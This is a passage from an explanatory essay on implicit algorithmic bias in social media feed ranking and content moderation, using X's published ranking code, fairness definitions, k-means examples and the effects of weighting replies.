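# Implicit algorithmic bias in content ranking and moderation: what it is, how it is measured and whether designers foresee it

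## How platforms decide what people see

Implicit algorithmic bias in social media is a systematic, arguably unfair, and unintended tilt in what a platform shows or removes that results from design choices. For example, a platform might give one political camp more reach than another, or remove more posts in one dialect than in another. Judging such a case requires knowing how the system that sorts posts works, especially which parts people set by hand and which parts a model learns from data.

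Recommender systems are central to how platforms decide what people see. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that picks, from a large set of items, the ones a user will see. Platforms need one because there is far too much to read. Users of X, formerly Twitter, post roughly 500 million times a day, according to the company's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking posts, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), a guide by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

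An algorithmic feed is a list of posts that a recommender system selects and orders for each user by predicted scores. The older alternative, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. X still offers one in its Following tab, and Facebook also offers one, as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains. Newest-first ordering is also an algorithm, though a very simple one, and Narayanan argues that it isn't neutral either, because accounts that already have a wide reach tend to gain more reach under it too.

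### One post through the feed

X is the best-documented example because the company has published much of its feed code since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced a single post through the version of the code that X released in September 2025. The post is a reply by a user who pays for X's blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow. When the viewer opens the For You timeline, the software works through four stages.

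It starts by finding some 1,700 candidate posts per request. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. In the notes to the 2025 code, X put the share from its index of such posts at about half. The rest come from strangers, and the reply in the example can reach the viewer only if one of about 35 sources of strangers' posts retrieves it. These sources rely on models of what users are interested in and whom they interact with. This stage removes by far the most posts. Out of 500 million posts a day, it selects between three and four in a million for each request, and the others are never scored. Small faults here can change the whole feed. In July 2026, X fixed an error that may have filled the main feed with more material from accounts that users did not follow, as MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported.

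Before scoring posts, the software drops duplicates, anything older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. It then fetches information about the rest, such as whether the author has the checkmark. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the viewer is to react to each post in each of 15 ways, and the software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. With the default values in the code, the software multiplies the score of the reply in the example by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score.

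After scoring, the software filters the posts again. In the 2025 code, four of these filters can remove posts that Grok, X's large language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. These four are off by default in the published code, but X can turn them on without changing the code. In the last stage, assembly, the software combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggested accounts to follow, at positions that programmers have fixed in the code.

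In January 2026 X published a rewritten system whose ranking model uses the transformer architecture of the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The order of the steps has barely changed. In the description X (2026) gave with its May release, the system still gathers candidate posts, scores them and selects from them, with filters before and after. Meta describes a similar process for Facebook's feed, with four steps that begin with gathering every new post the user could see.

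### The score

The number that orders the feed is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance that this viewer will react to this post in a particular way, such as by liking, replying to or reposting it. Each w is a weight, a number that staff set to control how much that reaction counts. Weights can be negative. For example, X's 2026 model predicts the chance that the viewer will block or mute the author, report the post or mark it as "not interested", and a high chance of any of these lowers the post's rank.

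A model learns the p's from records of past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the task as looking up how people similar to this viewer reacted to posts similar to this one. Engagement here means the recorded reactions to a post, including viewing time. Companies also have other goals, such as earning advertising revenue and getting people to come back next month, but nobody can trace revenue to the decision to show one person one post. Companies can measure engagement for every post within seconds, so they use it as a proxy for these larger goals.

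Narayanan found that the formula Facebook introduced in 2018 as "meaningful social interactions" used a learned model for the probabilities but manually defined weights, the w's. He noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter kept its weights apart from its code because staff changed them so often, and so had to publish them separately in 2023. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link then counted forty times as much as liking it.

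Peter Mick, an X user who reviews every release with the help of an AI model, listed the December 2026 weights in a thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. This is one person's reading of the code, and it gives a like a weight of 0.708 and a "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested", while for a second post the chances are 4% and 0.02%. If we ignore all other reactions and add up each chance multiplied by its weight, the first post scores about 0.015 and the second about 0.017, so the second scores higher even though the viewer is less likely to like it.

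- First post: 0.10 × 0.708 − 0.001 × 55.72 = 0.0151
- Second post: 0.04 × 0.708 − 0.0002 × 55.72 = 0.0172

The second post ranks higher. By Mick's account, the weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August. With that weight and everything else unchanged, including the model's predictions, the first post scores 0.0276 and the second 0.0197, so the first ranks higher. The effect of such changes on real feeds is a much larger question when they apply to replies or reposts and millions of authors adapt to them.

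People choose a ranking system's objective, the quantity it maximises, and they choose which reactions to include before deciding how to weight them. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when clickbait thumbnails had become so common that the company switched to expected watch time. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

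### Rules, classifiers and thresholds

Moderation decides which posts a platform permits, and ranking affects how many people see them. Moderation starts from written rules. Some follow the law, as with copyright or images of child abuse. Others are the company's own, and Northeastern University's *Introduction to Content Moderation* lists hate speech, bullying and pornography as common examples. No company can have people read every post, so platforms apply the rules with a mix of software and human reviewers.

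The software is mostly a set of classifiers. A classifier is a model that gives each post a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break a particular rule. The platform acts when the score passes a threshold that someone has set. A company might remove posts above 0.95 automatically, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. If it lowers the removal threshold to 0.85, it automatically removes more hate speech but also more posts that broke no rule. A better classifier reduces this trade-off, but someone still has to decide which mistake is worse. Thresholds can also apply to accounts. By Mick's reading, X labels an account as adult once its software has flagged three of the account's latest five posts.

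Platforms can remove a post or demote it. Demotion, which users often call shadowbanning, leaves the post up but lowers its reach. The filters in X's 2025 code cover this whole range, from what X calls "hard-filtering" to "coarse-grained downranking".

Demotion can drastically reduce a post's reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading from person to person through a network and lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction made almost no difference, but a 20% reduction cut the post's reach tenfold, because each person who misses a post also fails to pass it on, and below a certain point the chain dies out. He puts no weight on the exact figures, which come from a simplified model. Still, the person who sets a demotion cannot easily predict its effect from its size.

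A shadowban is hard to notice because the post stays up and followers may still see it. Reach also varies so much between posts that a week of low reach doesn't prove a shadowban, so people who complain of one are sometimes wrong. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows users the labels on their posts or accounts that might limit visibility (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*; Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*).

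Demotion makes moderation hard to separate from ranking. A classifier's hate-speech score can feed directly into the ranking and lower a post by degrees, without a separate decision to punish anyone. Large language models are bringing the two closer together. Besides the safety labels, Grok can mark posts on X as "low quality" or give them a "slop" score, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either term in the 2025 code. Mick reports a newer label for posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its score, although Mick could not confirm that this change was fully switched on. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

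### What people set and what a model learns

| Stage | What people choose | What a model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Which sources to search, how many posts to take from each, the age limit | Which users and which posts resemble each other |
| Scoring | The objective, the weights, multipliers such as the 0.75 for strangers' posts | The chance that this viewer will react in each way |
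| Moderation | The rules, the labels, the thresholds, removal or demotion, the languages covered | How far a post resembles earlier examples of rule-breaking |
| Assembly | The places for advertisements, the limits on repeated authors, the default tab | Little, in X's 2025 code |

Two of these choices, language and defaults, are easy to overlook. A classifier works well only in the languages for which its builders trained and tested it. Ranking rules can also depend on language. On Mick's reading, X has since December tried out new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers only on people who read the language of the post. Defaults matter because X reopens on whichever timeline the user had open last, so a person who never touches the tabs stays on the timeline the company first showed them. The code also contains defaults, in the form of switches and numbers that staff can change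 while the system runs and that can differ between groups of users in an experiment.

Over time, models have taken over many of the choices that staff once made by hand. In 2010, staff set almost all of Facebook's formula, including how much more a photo should count than a line of text. By 2018, a model was learning preferences of that kind separately for each user, but staff still set the weights on reactions and a multiplier that favoured friends and family. Narayanan reads the multiplier as a deliberate attempt to work against the logic of engagement. In 2026, X announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be true of the prediction model's inputs, but the same description includes a weighted sum, a correction for repeated authors, an adjustment for strangers' posts and a dozen filters. People now set fewer numbers than they did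 in 2010, and each of those numbers affects every post.

The two columns overlap somewhat. Companies often settle a weight by an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the changed feed and analysts compare its behaviour with everyone else's, so data informs the manual choice. People also choose what a model learns to predict. Still, either column can go wrong independently of the other. Even if a model predicted every reaction correctly, for every group of users and in every language, the weight on replies would still affect how high posts with many replies and few likes rank, and therefore how visible the people who tend to write them are.

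## What counts as bias when the training data is not at fault

The definition of bias determines whether the term covers a tilt that comes from the weight on replies rather than from flawed training data. Many writers start from the definition in Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, in their sense, if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

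Under this definition, bias must be both systematic and unfair. A random fault that loses one person's post may be unfair to the author, but it isn't systematic. Showing Portuguese speakers mostly Portuguese posts is systematic, but few people would call it unfair. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so a system can be biased even if everyone who built it meant well.

*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes in detail the three kinds of bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished by origin.

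- **Preexisting bias** comes from society at large or from individuals who shape the system, and it mostly gets in without anyone's conscious effort. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an example from the cleaning of training text. Engineers used lists of blocked words to remove toxic material, and the lists also removed language that LGBTQI+ communities use to talk about sexual health. A platform that moderated posts with such a list would import the same prejudice.
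- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tools, from using an algorithm in a setting it doesn't suit, or from turning a matter of judgement into a number. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a case that fits here. Collaborative filtering, a common way to recommend things, shows each user what similar users liked, so it can't recommend a new item that nobody has seen yet. The "low quality" label that Grok puts on some X posts may be another case, since it reduces a vague judgement to a label.
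- **Emergent bias** appears in use, after the design is finished, because society's values have changed or because the users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. Suppose a platform writes its list of banned slurs when nearly all its users write in English, and then grows in a country where one of those words is an ordinary word for a vegetable. Nobody has touched the system, but it now removes recipes.

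Simon and colleagues report a criticism that research on fairness in machine learning has focused on preexisting bias and neglected technical and emergent bias. The weights and thresholds of a feed fall largely within the two neglected categories.

### Where bias sits and who answers for it

Stinson thinks these categories are too coarse. Her example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps as people drove and reported them to help a city decide which roads to repair. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* recounts that people in lower-income neighbourhoods were less likely to have smartphones, so the app undercounted their potholes. The bias could be preexisting, because phones were unequally spread before the app existed; technical, because the app needs hardware that only some phones have; or emergent, because the actual users differed from the ones the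 designers expected. Stinson writes that "it is hard to say" which it is.

Categories can overlap and still be useful, but these three kinds of bias are supposed to help designers find the source of a problem and fix it. For Street Bump, they point to three different sources.

She proposes instead that we ask separately where in the system the bias is and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Answering one question does little to answer the other. We can't infer from a skewed dataset that the people who collected it were careless, or from programmers' good intentions that their model is unbiased.

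To locate bias, Stinson divides the making of a machine-learning system into five stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and using it. Her example of bias in algorithm design is YouTube's decision to optimise its recommendations for engagement rather than user satisfaction or the reliability of sources. Her example of bias in model building is the British exam scandal of 2020. After the UK cancelled its final school exams because of COVID-19, officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, A*, the model could not give one to any pupil there, however good that pupil's own record was. The historical data was complete, and Stinson considers it reasonable to correct for schools whose teachers grade generously. She attributes the fault to how tightly the model tied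 each pupil's grade to the school's past results.

Some critics doubt that anyone can say where a bias lies. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* takes Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which penalised women, and asks whether the problem lay in the training data, the type of algorithm, the marginalisation of women in the technology industry or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. It concludes that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them". That is a fair warning against stopping at the first cause found. Still, a platform can change a weight in its algorithm much faster than it can change the technology industry, so it is worth knowing whether the weight contributes to the bias.

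### The dispute over data

The best-known argument about where bias arises began in June 2020, when a Twitter user ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a model that turns blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones, and got a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the model had learned from mostly white faces, and that exactly the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange and the many replies.

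Much of the quarrel was about tone, and the two sides disagreed less on substance than it seemed. LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features (the properties of each example that the model uses), the architecture of the model, the objective function and how people deploy the system. His narrower claim was that engineers used to design features by hand and put their own biases into them, whereas modern networks learn features from raw inputs, which "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias".

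Other researchers disputed even that. Maxim Raginsky pointed out that what a model learns depends on the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and he asked why people forget this when the subject is bias. Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing relieves designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions.

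LeCun may well have been right about the main cause of bias in PULSE, but his argument applies poorly to feeds. Even without hand-engineered features, X's ranking depends on weights that staff set. Those weights are part of the objective function, which is on LeCun's own list.

A year later, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker gave a more technical reply in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. She argued that choices in a model's design can cause bias or make it worse, and that there are limits to what better data can do. To repair a dataset, people must know in advance which attributes will lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, which discusses her argument, adds that both conditions rarely hold in practice.

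Hooker's examples include how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that add noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record. Few people would suspect it, but either choice can change how accurate a model is for groups with few examples in the data. Differential privacy can do this because the same amount of noise obscures a pattern based on fifty people far more than one based on fifty thousand.

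Few researchers would now claim that bias comes only from data. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) treats the distinction between data-driven and design-driven bias as standard, and counts the choice of features, objectives and evaluation metrics as part of design. Birhane lists "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths.

### A neutral rule

Stinson argues that whether an algorithm can be biased depends on what "algorithm" means. Her paper centres on the objection that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics can't be prejudiced. That is true but trivial if an algorithm is a bare piece of logic. If the word means a whole system, such as a police force's use of facial recognition, an algorithm can clearly be biased. Computer scientists usually mean something in between, a set of rules for performing a specific task. In that sense, the same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory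 for another.

Her example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in the 2020/21 school year to assign pupils studying online to virtual classrooms. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were the last to get one. Pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian.

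Stinson calculated from the 2000 United States census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people, a ninefold difference. A surname's initial therefore works as a proxy for race, meaning a seemingly innocent attribute that correlates with a sensitive one. The list of names was accurate, so the data contained no errors to correct.

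She contrasts this with an exam she once supervised at a large university. The students sat in alphabetical order across several halls, and all but one of the roughly 80 students in her hall whose surnames began with Z were Asian. The rule sorted people by race as effectively as in Toronto, but nobody lost anything by it, because every hall had the same lighting, desks and paper. In Toronto the rule allocated something scarce. A feed also does this, because only a few posts can be at the top.

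Alphabetical order has also measurably disadvantaged people where nothing was obviously scarce. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied grades at a large American university that uses the teaching software Canvas. By default, Canvas presents students' work in order of surname, and graders tend to give lower marks as they go. KQED reported that students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100. Graders also wrote more negative and less polite comments on work they reached later, according to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*.

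This bias requires both tired graders and a default setting that keeps submissions in a fixed order. If Canvas shuffled the submissions for every assignment, as the researchers suggest, graders would be just as tired, but their tiredness would affect different students each time. The fixed order makes the disadvantage systematic. Many readers of a feed also tire before they reach the end.

### A neutral objective

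A rule like alphabetical order is at least visible. An objective can disadvantage a group in a way that is harder to see, and Stinson's example is k-means, one of the most basic tools in machine learning. It divides people or things into k clusters, each with a centre, and engineers have used it for market segmentation and for grouping search results and news. It looks for the centres that make this sum as small as possible:

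cost = the sum, over all people, of (distance to the nearest centre)²

The formula doesn't refer to any group and counts everyone once, but it can still go wrong. Suppose a platform places 105 users on a line according to their taste. The majority consists of fifty users at 0 and fifty at 10, and the minority consists of five users at 20. The platform can offer only two selections of posts, so k is 2, and each user receives the selection whose centre is nearest.

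There are two sensible ways to split the users. If the majority shares one centre, at 5, and the minority has its own, at 20, the total squared distance from users to their centres is 100 × 5² = 2,500. If the users at 0 have one centre and the users at 10 share the other with the minority, the shared centre is at about 10.9 and the total is about 455. K-means therefore produces the second split. Both centres end up close to the majority, and the minority gets a selection far from its taste.

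Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, found the same pattern in real data. When they ran ordinary k-means on a standard dataset drawn from the United States census, the average squared distance from a person to their cluster's center was up to 15% higher for women than for men, and up to four times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for white people.

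They proposed a different objective. It takes the average cost for each group separately and makes the larger of the averages as small as possible:

fair cost = max(average cost in group A, average cost in group B)

The solution usually gives both groups the same average cost. For the 105 users, it moves the second centre to about 15.9.

| Objective | Centres | Average cost, majority | Average cost, minority | Average cost, everyone |
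|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 0 and 10.9 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 4.3 |
| K-means with each minority member counted 20 times | 5 and 20 | 25 | 0 | 23.8 |
| Fair k-means | 0 and 15.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

Under the fair solution, the average squared distance between users and their cluster centers is about four times as high as under ordinary k-means, and a company might reasonably hesitate to accept that for the sake of five users. The example exaggerates the trade-off because the minority is so small and so far from everyone else, but it shows that using the ordinary objective already involves a choice about how much worse to serve the majority in order to serve the minority better.

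During the dispute, LeCun also recommended equalising how often each category appears in training, which the middle row does by counting each minority member twenty times. This helps the minority, but the original data was already accurate, since five of the 105 users really are at 20. Counting them twenty times is also the same calculation as multiplying their terms in the objective by twenty. As Alex Rubinsteyn told LeCun at the time, "that's also an algorithmic choice". For this kind of bias, whether we call the change repairing the data or changing the objective is partly a matter of words, and either way a person has to decide how much each user should count.

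Stinson makes a similar point about accuracy. Engineers often treat high average accuracy as the obvious goal, but a model can achieve it by working for the many people near the middle of a distribution while failing the few at its edges. She gives the example of blood-oxygen monitors. Their makers calibrated them on lighter skin, and the monitors often miss dangerously low oxygen levels in people with dark skin.

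### What "implicit" can mean

The people in these cases need not have wished anyone harm. They can be compared to people with implicit biases in the psychological sense, who judge a group less favourably without deciding to. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson develops this comparison in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), which argues that bias in both machines and people can emerge from patterns of information processing that look innocent.

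Johnson demonstrates this with a toy program that guesses from people's ages whether they are good with computers. The program stores examples that someone has already labelled. To judge a new person, it finds, say, the five examples closest in age and applies the label that most of them share. If most of the older people in the examples were bad with computers, it will classify an older newcomer as bad with computers too, even though no line of its code contains that stereotype. Johnson holds that some human biases work the same way, influencing what a person believes without being represented anywhere in the person's mind.

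Designers can't fix this kind of bias by deleting an offensive rule, because there isn't one. Deleting the sensitive attribute often fails too, because a program barred from using race can use postcodes and reach much the same result. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. Stopping the program from using proxies may make it less accurate.

Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so does not address whether algorithms themselves can be biased. The objection is largely right about Johnson's examples. In the toy program, the skew comes from whom the programmer sampled, how she labelled them or what society is like, and the voting rule only passes it on. But the idea of a proxy applies more widely than Johnson's use of it. Surnames served as a proxy for race in the Toronto school boards' case, even though the boards trained no model.

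The analogy also has a weakness, because it encourages people to study software with methods made for minds, although a weight of 0.75 has no conscious or unconscious attitudes. Birhane cites a warning from cognitive psychologists that carelessly applying tests of human bias to algorithms can mislead, because humans and algorithms differ so much.

For ranking and moderation, a looser meaning of "implicit" is more useful. A tilt is implicit if nobody set it as an aim, and explicit if somebody wrote it in on purpose, as when a platform boosts paying accounts. The label applies to the tilt rather than the code, because a single line of code can produce both kinds. The 0.75 multiplier in X's 2025 code is an explicit tilt against replies. If new users get most of their reach by replying to other people, the multiplier also tilts the feed against new users. This second tilt is implicit if nobody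 at X was aiming for it.

### From intended to unforeseeable

People who cause bias without aiming to can have very different states of mind. Stinson distinguishes them with the terms "reckless" and "negligent", borrowed from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wrote about the responsibilities of scientists. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have been aware of. Adding intended and unforeseeable bias gives a four-step scale that runs from intended through reckless and negligent to unforeseeable.

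Suppose a platform doubles the weight on replies, and posts by women then lose reach because many women avoid topics that attract hostile replies. If the staff doubled the weight to reduce women's reach, the bias was intended. Stinson's real-world example of intention is drawing election districts to disenfranchise certain voters. If an analyst had warned the staff about the likely effect and they went ahead without a good reason, they were reckless. If nobody thought of the effect, although the pattern was well known and a simple check would have revealed it, they were negligent. If the pattern arose only later, from a change in behaviour that no reasonable person could have predicted, the bias was unforeseeable.

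Only the first of these is explicit. Calling a bias "implicit" therefore doesn't presuppose that designers are unaware of it, and what companies knew about particular designs has to be established from evidence. A case can also move along the scale without any change to the code. Once someone has measured and reported the loss of reach, a company that leaves the weight in place can no longer claim not to know about it. If the company keeps the weight because it likes the effect on women's reach, the bias has become intended.

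The hardest distinction to make is between negligent and unforeseeable bias, because it depends on what people should have known. Stinson thinks the Toronto case may fall in a grey area. She finds negligence easier to establish in a 2016 paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Its authors apparently expected no harm, but plenty of published evidence showed that such research had a discredited history and that courts and police don't select suspects evenly. She is more lenient about YouTube. She knows of no evidence that the team expected radicalisation when it optimised for engagement, which might have seemed a reasonable stand-in for satisfaction at the time.

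How much people should have known also depends on how easily they could have found out. A school board that assigns classrooms once a year has little chance to test its method. A platform that runs A/B tests can compare a new weight with the old one before applying it to most users, so it has less excuse for overlooking a large effect. But it can only compare groups it can identify, and many platforms don't know their users' race or politics.

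Outside philosophy, people often assume that no one is responsible for bias that no one intended. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* is an interview study in which some participants, mainly developers and entrepreneurs, accepted that bias was a problem but concluded that, because it was unintentional, they were not responsible for it and had no obligation to correct it. One developer said, "we're using the data we can get". The conclusion doesn't follow. Drivers who hit someone while looking at their phones don't intend to, but we still hold them responsible for not watching the road.

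### Whether every ranking is biased

A more basic objection to the concept is that every ranking favours something, whether recent posts, popular ones or those by friends. Johnson herself writes that "bias exists everywhere induction does". If all rankings are biased, calling one biased is uninformative unless there is a standard of fairness to judge it by. There is no agreed standard, and Simon and colleagues cite a count of more than twenty notions of fairness in AI research.

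Some of these notions are incompatible. The classic case is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the software's predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved the same year that no system can satisfy three plausible conditions of fairness at once unless its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

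The same conflict arises in moderation. For example, two communities might each write 1,000 posts, with 100 breaking a rule in the first and 20 in the second. In both, a classifier catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts, and 80% of the posts it removes broke the rule, so it treats the communities identically by these two measures.

| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 20 |
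| Posts removed | 100 | 20 |
| Of those, rightly removed | 80 | 16 |
| Of those, wrongly removed | 20 | 4 |
| Share of innocent posts removed | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 4 of 980 (0.4%) |

An innocent post in the first community is more than five times as likely to be removed as one in the second. Correct figures can support both that community's claim that the system is biased and the company's claim that it is even-handed.

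The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who calls a ranking biased without saying more, but not against Friedman and Nissenbaum, whose definition requires unfairness as well as a systematic difference. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of bias in hiring, takes up another common definition, which likewise requires unequal effects "without a justified reason". Under either definition, someone who alleges bias has to say who loses, what they lose, which comparison shows the loss and why the difference is unjustified. Others can then dispute each part. The comparison has its own technical difficulties, such as choosing a numerical baseline.

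Many cases are clear even though people disagree about standards. A surname beginning with Z is not a good reason to miss two weeks of school under any of the twenty notions of fairness. At the other end, hardly anyone thinks a spammer is entitled to equal reach. The disputed cases lie in between, where people who accept the same measurements can still reach different verdicts because they apply different standards.

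The choice of standard also determines which biases people look for. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) observes that audits usually specify a limited set of biases in advance, such as differences in what a platform recommends to users of different races or genders. It examines whether platforms favour content from former colonial powers in the countries they once ruled. An audit that compared only what men and women in such a country are recommended could find no difference and still miss this favouritism.

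*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) adds the standard of whether a system treats people as sources of knowledge, which suits moderation particularly well. If a platform disproportionately labels one group's posts as spam or low quality, the group's members lose reach, and other people also come to treat what they know as not worth hearing.

Some critics reject the whole approach. *Bias in the Machine?* argues that statistical parity and technical mitigation alone cannot achieve fairness, and Birhane reports the complaint that the word "bias" is too abstract and makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect. These are good reasons not to treat a favourable number as proof that a platform is just, but weaker reasons to give up the word, since people who want to hold a company responsible for a bias still have to show that it exists and where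 it comes from.

### The working definition

From here on, implicit algorithmic bias means a systematic, arguably unfair and unintended tilt that results from design choices. "Systematic" excludes one-off errors. "Arguably unfair" means that someone can state a standard that the tilt violates and give reasons for that standard, even if others prefer a different one. "Design choices" include objectives, weights, thresholds, rules and defaults. "Unintended" separates implicit from explicit bias and means only that nobody aimed to produce the tilt, regardless of how much the designers knew.

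Data bias, by contrast, is a tilt that a system learns from unrepresentative or prejudiced training data. Engineers can tell the two apart by changing the design choice while holding the data and the model's predictions fixed. If halving the weight on replies shrinks the tilt, the weight was causing at least part of it. If the tilt disappears only when engineers retrain the model on more representative examples, the data was the main cause. In many real cases, either change will reduce the tilt.

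The test works best soon after a change, because a feed produces much of its own training data. Suppose a weight pushes certain authors down. Fewer people see their posts, so fewer react to them, and the next version of the model learns from those records that people rarely react to these authors. Restoring the old weight may then not restore their reach. Anyone who examined the training data at that point would find few reactions to their posts and could easily conclude that the weight was justified, even though it had caused the drop in reactions.

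## How rewarding engagement tilts a feed

If gardening posts mostly get likes and immigration posts mostly get replies, a higher weight on replies moves immigration posts up the feed and gardening posts down, even though neither topic is in the formula.

### When a reply is worth 27 likes

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights that Twitter published in 2023 as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose post A is a picture of a puppy, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the viewer will like it and a 0.2% chance that they will reply. Post B insults the viewer's political party, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply.

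| | Score with 2023 weights (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | Score with August 2026 weights (like 0.5, reply 5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077 | 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.060 |
| Post B | 0.010 + 0.135 = 0.145 | 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060 |

If a thousand such viewers saw each post, A would get about 102 reactions and B about 30. Under the 2023 weights, B still scores nearly twice as high. For these two posts, B wins whenever a reply is worth more than ten likes:

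0.02 × like + 0.01 × reply > 0.10 × like + 0.002 × reply

0.008 × reply > 0.08 × like

reply > 10 × like

In 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes in X's ranking system, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted as much as 150 likes, according to an analysis by Solomon Messing cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

In the weights it published in August 2026, X cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. The blog post *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists a like at 0.5, so a reply is worth ten likes and the two posts tie. With Mick's December figure of 0.708 for a like, the puppy post ranks first if an ordinary reply still counts 5.0. But Mick also puts a reply between two people who follow each other at 20 points, or about 28 likes, so among friends the post that starts an argument would still come first.

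Most pairs of real posts are further from the break-even point than these two examples. When Li and Gao put the 2026 weights into a simulation of X's ranking, the order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders. Presumably, posts that draw many replies also tend to draw many likes. Their model also used only 18 facts about each post and its author, while X's used several thousand, so it may have been worse at distinguishing the puppy post from the sneering one.

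### Which posts gain from replies

Li and Gao's results suggest that a high weight on replies can favour mainstream news over unreliable sites. Using a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 American election, they compared posts that linked to unreliable news sites with posts that linked to mainstream ones and had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on the average unreliable post, and 46% on the average mainstream one. When they halved the weight on replies in a simulation, exposure shifted towards the unreliable sites.

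Li and Gao then tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74% of them left the unreliable sites relatively better off than the 2023 weights did. They attribute this to adding the terms together rather than to the particular weights. In a weighted sum, enough likes and reposts can always make up for missing replies, at a rate fixed by the weights. They propose multiplying the sum by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that falls toward 0 when few replies and quotes are predicted. At one setting, this cut the unreliable sites' share of exposure by about 8%.

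These results are simulated, and the advantage is relative. In the real data, posts linking to unreliable sites received on average only a third as many impressions as posts linking to mainstream ones. Only about 2% of the collection linked to a rated site.

X's engineers seem to have had a similar idea about the mix of reactions. In the December code, Mick found a rule that had been built but switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity".

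### Angry posts

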